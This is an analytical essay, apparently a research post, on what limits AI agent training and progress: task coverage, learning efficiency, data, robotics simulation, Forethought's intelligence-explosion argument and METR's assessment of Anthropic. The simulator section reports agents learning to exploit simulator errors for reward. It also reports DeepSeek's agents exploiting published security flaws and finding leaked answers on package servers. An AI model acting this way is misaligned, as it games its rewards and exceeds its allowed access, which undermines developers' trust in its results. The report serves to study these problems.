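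DeepMind also put the agent in worlds made by Genie 3, a model that generates each new view of a scene in response to the player's actions. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and improved by 25 points or more on many of them. It also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. The tasks mainly involved finding the way to something, so the result is only weak evidence about handling objects. According to Zhang and colleagues, environments written in code are generally easier to control and check, but learned simulators can cover many more kinds of world.

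### Records of real use

People who use agents supply tasks that no designer would think of. DeepSeek asked its staff and partner organisations to use its latest model in their daily work and, if willing, to share the records. It copied the tools that appeared in these records, including how each tool formats its results, and rebuilt the situations in which the model had failed. For programming, it kept the sessions that were most complex or had gone worst.

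A user's complaint records one failure but gives no way to score another attempt, so it cannot train an agent by itself. Rebuilding the situation turns it into a task that an agent can try hundreds of times. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* has an official GDPval-AA rating of 1,600, compared with 1,427 for the previous Flash model, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons against the previous one. The new model is also larger and was pretrained differently, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from real-use data.

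Data from real use grows with the number of users, but companies may not allow training on it. Forethought notes that suppliers currently win business customers by promising "we will never train on your data". The data is also a biased sample, because people stop giving an agent the jobs it does badly.

### Whether the supply can grow without limit

Optimists argue that agents can keep improving by training on tasks they create, because stronger agents can create harder tasks. AlphaZero is the best precedent, since it far surpassed human play using only games against itself. But everything there is to know about chess follows from its rules. Wei and colleagues point out that someone who could interact only with a Python interpreter might master every detail of Python but would never learn what is in real software projects. Similarly, a model with access only to an interpreter can get better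 at using what it knows, but it has to get new facts about hospitals or tax law from outside.

Even when given real material, models tend to repeat themselves. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, the model mostly made one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Asking it to remove large pieces of code gave better training data, and mixing in bugs based on a project's history gave the best. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, the useful bugs came from only a few of the original issues. DeepSeek removes much model-written text from its pretraining data because that text mostly rewords what is already there. Developers can prevent some of this repetition by starting from varied real material, but the supply of data still depends on the supply of that material.

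Simulators create a different problem because agents can learn to exploit their consistent errors. Suppose a simulated shop always refunds orders after 60 days and the real shop never does. An agent that discovers this will earn more reward by relying on it, and further training in the simulator will strengthen the habit. The danger remains when agents train on real software. DeepSeek's agents exploited recently published security flaws and found leaked answers on servers that distribute software packages. Periodic tests in the real environment can reveal bad habits, so simulators reduce the need for real experience but do not eliminate it.

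Data quality is another limit. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the quality of the best data that developers can easily get from experts or their work. To exceed it, a model would have to produce the data itself, for example by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training on the improved answer.

Bug-planting has this ceiling because the hidden answer is code that people wrote, and the agent learns to restore it. A task that rewards making a program run faster avoids the ceiling, since a timer can measure a solution that is faster than any person's.

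Forethought replies that setting and checking a problem is often easier than solving it. For example, multiplying 83 by 97 is quicker than finding the factors of 8,051. DeepSeek's trip-planning tasks are similar. The model that produced them had a 12% success rate on them, which is good evidence for this view. The argument is weaker where checking is as hard as solving. A model can easily generate the task of finding a better research strategy than any person has devised, but it has no quick way to check whether a proposed strategy is better.

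Forethought therefore expects the ceiling to slow progress once, without stopping it from speeding up. If three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and building better data makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months instead. This conclusion depends on the increase staying at 50%. If each generation's work were harder to check than the last, the percentage would grow and could cancel the acceleration. But Forethought notes that much training data is already close to the best human level, so if progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

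### Robots

Language models could first learn from text on the web, but no comparable store of robot actions exists. A video of someone pouring tea does not record how hard they gripped the pot. A model's general knowledge does not fill this gap either. Games are much more forgiving of mistakes than real kitchens, yet Gemini models completed only 3.2% to 7.0% of SIMA 2's tasks before any training on game actions.

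Robots also have to practise in real time. If a robot needed 24,000 attempts, the number that Li, Wang and colleagues used for their bug-fixing agent, and each took two minutes plus one minute for someone to clean up and put everything back, one robot would need 50 days without a break. To reset a bug-fixing task, a programmer can restore the same files before every attempt.

Developers therefore look for substitutes, such as simulations, videos of people, and hand-held grippers that record a person's movements. Levine, a robotics researcher and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, criticises these substitutes in the essay "Sporks of AGI", named after the utensil that is meant to replace both a spoon and a fork but is not very good as either. Substitute data helps only with behaviour that works both in the substitute and on the robot. As one reader summarises the argument, this overlap shrinks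 as models become more powerful, because a stronger model can tell the two kinds of data apart and learn them separately. Developers can hide the differences, for instance by making simulated and real images look alike, but this also hides information that the model could have used. Levine accepts substitutes as a supplement to real robot data.

Some readers thought this was obviously right, and others thought it was obviously wrong. One objected that what matters is how much real data a robot needs, since a tennis player can learn most of the game through drills before facing real opponents. Another suggested that varying the simulation widely enough would make its errors matter less, and that simulators might improve faster than models get better at detecting their flaws.

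Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* (2026), is much more hopeful about simulation. Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models, with large-scale imitation first and RL afterwards. Early chatbots trained by imitation were unreliable. For example, they treated their own earlier mistakes as evidence, a problem that RL largely fixed. Vedder calls robotics "science rich and data poor", and its models are now similarly unreliable. Laboratories correct them with DAgger, which relies on people to show the robot the right actions, but people can't do this for every new task. Vedder proposes recreating real situations in a conventional physics simulator, using RL there, and returning the trained model to the robot.

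Vedder also reports progress with imitation. OpenAI pretrained GPT-6 Astra partly on first-person video of people and recordings of people steering robots by remote control, and the model can control robots on basic tasks without further training. This is encouraging for the first half of the plan, but it does not test RL in simulation.

Simulations may soon take less human work to build. *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* (O'Shei, 2026) discusses research in which coding agents set up simulated scenes and write the rewards, without any human demonstrations. In one task, a robot arm drops a syringe into a disposal box, and the agent can vary the box or rewrite the reward whenever the arm fails. O'Shei worries that the robot will adapt to the simulator's assumptions instead of to the friction, loose joints and sensor noise of a real machine.

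Levine and Vedder disagree less than their titles suggest. Both want a model to learn from real data and both allow some simulation, but they differ over how much of the later practice can take place in a simulator. Researchers could test this by giving small and large models the same real data, adding increasing amounts of simulated practice, and measuring success on physical robots. If Levine is right, the extra practice should help the large models less, because they are better at distinguishing the simulator from the real world. If it helped the large models as much as the small ones, robots could do most of their practice in simulation.

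## Which of the three limits binds

Developers can make up for a shortage of one input by using more of another. When real robot time is scarce, for example, they can have the robot practise in a simulator. Much of the disagreement about what holds agents back is over how far this substitution can go. Some researchers think agents mainly lack tasks to practise on, and others think they lack a better way of learning. Still others think no shortage lasts, because developers find ways around it.

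### Three positions

The coverage view is that current methods are good enough:

1. Pretraining followed by reinforcement learning (RL) works in any field that has good tasks and graders.
2. Agents fail at most jobs because nobody has built tasks that cover those jobs.
3. Developers can afford to build enough of them.

Mechanize's founders come closest to holding all three premises, and Yao's essay supports the first. The third matters most, because covering every occupation could cost a few billion dollars or several trillion, depending on whether agents need fresh practice for each employer. Money may not be enough, since Forethought notes that data on programming is abundant but far less data demonstrates good research taste.

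The learning view is that agents need a new learning procedure:

1. People learn a job from far less experience than current training methods need.
2. Workplaces differ and keep changing, so developers can never finish building tasks for all of them.
3. Notes and long contexts cannot make up the difference.

Sutskever argues for the first premise, and Sutton's big world hypothesis supports the second. Patel calculates that a pass-or-fail score provides almost no information when an agent rarely succeeds, which helps explain why covering hard tasks through RL is so expensive. But the learning view depends on the third premise. In ARC-AGI-3, the best models learned short, unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people, using only their contexts. Supporters of the learning view therefore have to show that jobs differ from these games, and the best candidate for that difference is that jobs require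 skill nobody can write down.

The substitution view is that no single limit holds for long:

1. More of one input can make up for a shortage of another.
2. Developers move their spending to whichever shortage is hurting them most.
3. These exchanges stay affordable as agents improve.

Forethought comes closest to this view, and progress in 2025 gives it some support. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that a large expansion of RL would bring agents to eight-hour tasks by August of that year. RL did expand greatly, but there was no such jump. The doubling time for the length of agents' tasks fell from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135. This moderate gain fits the view that RL was one of several inputs that mattered, though it could also mean that RL was giving poor returns. This view depends mainly on the third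 premise, since an exchange that works today may become too expensive later.

The three views imply different things about the next two years.

| View | What to expect by the end of 2028 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Agents become dependable in one field after another, soon after developers build tasks for it | A field has thousands of good tasks, and agents still fail at ordinary jobs in it |
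| Learning | Test scores keep rising, but agents still fail at work peculiar to one small team | Agents trained by today's methods learn an unfamiliar job within weeks from notes and feedback |
| Substitution | Overall progress keeps its pace or speeds up, while the shortage that developers complain about changes | One shortage slows progress for a year or more despite heavy spending on ways around it |

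### Where one input can replace another

More efficient learning reduces the need for data. Suppose current methods need recordings of 3.75 million tasks to learn a job, and each worker does 1,250 tasks a year. Collecting these from 1,000 workers would take three years. A learning procedure that was ten times as efficient would cut this to less than four months, and so would recording 10,000 workers. So for a common job, a developer can choose between better learning and more data. If only 100 people in the world do the job, recording all of them would take 30 years with current methods and three years with the more efficient procedure.

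The distinction between learning and data depends partly on how one counts synthetic data. Forethought measures sample efficiency by how much real-world data an AI needs, so it counts synthetic data as a way of improving efficiency. If a model could turn each recorded task into nine equally useful new ones, the developer would need a tenth as many recordings. Someone else might count the new tasks as additional data.

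Broad pretraining reduces the amount of RL needed to reach a given level of capability. If it raises an agent's success rate on a task from 0.02% to 2%, the agent needs an average of 50 attempts per success instead of 5,000. But broad pretraining also makes harder tasks learnable through RL, so a developer with a better pretrained model may well want to run more RL. Pretraining and RL can replace each other to some extent, but each also makes the other more valuable.

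Models can build environments too, which replaces expert labour with computing power. This works for tasks like DeepSeek's trip planning but helps much less with tasks that require judgement.

Some experience comes only from the outside world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), Narayanan argues that agents such as travel bookers have to encounter real failures to learn from them. Developers have to wait for these failures, and customers may not want to use a system that still makes mistakes. Suppose an airline error occurs once in 10,000 bookings, and willing customers make 500 bookings a day. The agent will encounter the error about once every 20 days, so collecting ten examples will take more than six months. More computing power can't speed up the bookings, and a simulator can reproduce the error only if its designers know about it.

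Which limit binds therefore depends on the work. For software with good tests, developers can usually trade one input for another. For rare jobs that people learn mostly by doing them, there are few substitutes for more efficient learning.

### Forethought's argument and the paradigm tax

These exchanges would matter most if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Forethought considers a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs rapidly improve AI software inside a data centre while computing power grows only slowly. It dates the start to roughly when a company would make as much research progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Its argument that data shortages would slow this process without stopping it can be put in four steps:

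1. Software progress means getting the same capability from less computing power and less data, so it does not depend on having more data.
2. Better training data becomes harder to make once AIs surpass people, but by about the same proportion at each stage.
3. New techniques arrive without a large body of human writing about them, which is also about the same handicap at each stage.
4. A constant handicap makes every stage longer, but if each stage would have been shorter than the last, it still will be.

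Forethought calls the handicap in the third step the "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it. If AIs invented a replacement, there might be only a few papers about it, all written by AIs. Models that need many examples to learn a concept would learn the new technique poorly. They could match human researchers on today's methods but fall behind them on methods that AIs invented.

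A company could teach its models a new technique by having them write a large and varied body of material about it, or by improving how they learn. If a new design would bring progress forward by six months but teaching the AIs to work with it takes two, the company gains four months. If the design would save only one month, the company would ignore it and lose that month's progress. Forethought expects this delay to end once AIs can learn a new concept from a few papers, and would be surprised if all the data problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

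The first step is the weakest because, as Forethought itself considers quite plausible, better data may account for a large part of what researchers measure as software progress. Suppose software improvements cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, and half of that progress (on a logarithmic scale) comes from better data. Halving the required computing power then takes about 7.6 months. If data stopped improving, it would take about 15 months, which would use up Forethought's entire twofold allowance. This is a pessimistic case, since Forethought expects data to keep improving with more effort, but better data could also account for more than half of the progress.

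The same problem could stop the acceleration altogether. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. In its model, this allows AI progress to accelerate without more computing power. Suppose the ratio of these two growth rates is 1.2. If half the improvement came from human data and that source ran out, the ratio would fall to 0.6, and progress would slow over time.

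Forethought accepts this reasoning when the missing input is computing power. It writes that the explosion could very plausibly be blocked if algorithms improved only half as fast without larger training runs. Yet it treats the loss of human data as a fixed penalty at each stage. That assumption is much safer for mathematics and programming than for research judgement. Forethought is also unsure how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved so far, so the expected end of the paradigm tax depends on a trend that nobody has established.

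### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A small team spent 11 weeks at the company studying whether AI was speeding up its research. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures, most of which use Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index.

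| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The assessment therefore provides little evidence about whether agents' judgement is improving as quickly.

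METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts this more strongly, saying "There are no clear bottlenecks in the way." *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) is more cautious, because METR was not confident and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. The cautious reading is better because outsiders cannot tell which bottlenecks METR examined or how it ruled them out.

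The redactions covered much more than bottlenecks. METR states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. According to Bot Mutiny, this included estimates of algorithmic progress and other key measures. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

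The public version also gives no separate figures for the stages of training, so it can't show whether Anthropic had eased a shortage of RL, transfer or data. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread that began in 2024, suggests that the cause may have been RL. On Epoch AI's public index, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have obtained the gains from large-scale RL later. On this reading, RL had been Anthropic's binding limit until then.

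METR had access to internal data on RL and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI assistance, which counts against the RL explanation. But its reasons are redacted, and it accepts that other factors mattered in late 2025, when the change began. If a single gain from RL caused the acceleration, Anthropic's progress should stay steady at its new pace, whereas growing help from AI should make it keep speeding up.

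Some forecasters have already moved their predictions much earlier in response to METR's estimate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now think AI will probably match the value of a company's entire human research staff at some point in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most optimistic of them had given the research milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change, so the new forecasts would lose much of their support if RL explained most of the acceleration. If the new forecasts prove right, that would also count against the coverage view, since developers could hardly have built environments for every office job by then.

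### Limits outside the three

Computing power may matter more than RL, transfer or data. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much extra research labour it takes to double the pace of progress. Capability grows through larger training runs and better algorithms. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, then:

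pace of discovery ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays fixed, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about 12 times. By the same formula, doubling the pace of discovery again would take another fourfold increase in labour.

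Limited computing power is therefore already reducing what extra labour can achieve. Davidson thinks METR's findings count against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. The findings do not rule out a cap on progress at several times today's pace. Training time also limits progress. If each generation of models took three months to train, and training could not start until the previous generation was finished, a company could produce only four generations a year, however quickly its AIs had new ideas.

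A shortage of computing power would also be easy to mistake for one of the other limits. Developers use computing power to run RL, to pretrain models for broader knowledge and to generate tasks. If they ran short of it, all three would become scarcer, and substituting one for another would help much less.

A poor harness can severely limit an agent and make a capable model look unable to learn, but developers can often fix it easily. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games just by changing what the model could remember. The harness is therefore unlikely to remain the binding limit for long once someone notices the problem.

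Reliability over long tasks has been harder to improve. In OpenAI's internal work, the task length that agents could manage with 80% success rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes between March and October 2026. But reliability depends on training and tools, so low reliability doesn't show which input is missing. An agent that stops before checking its work may need better rewards, while one that doesn't know a team's unwritten rules may need a better way to learn them, and OpenAI's success rates count both as failures.
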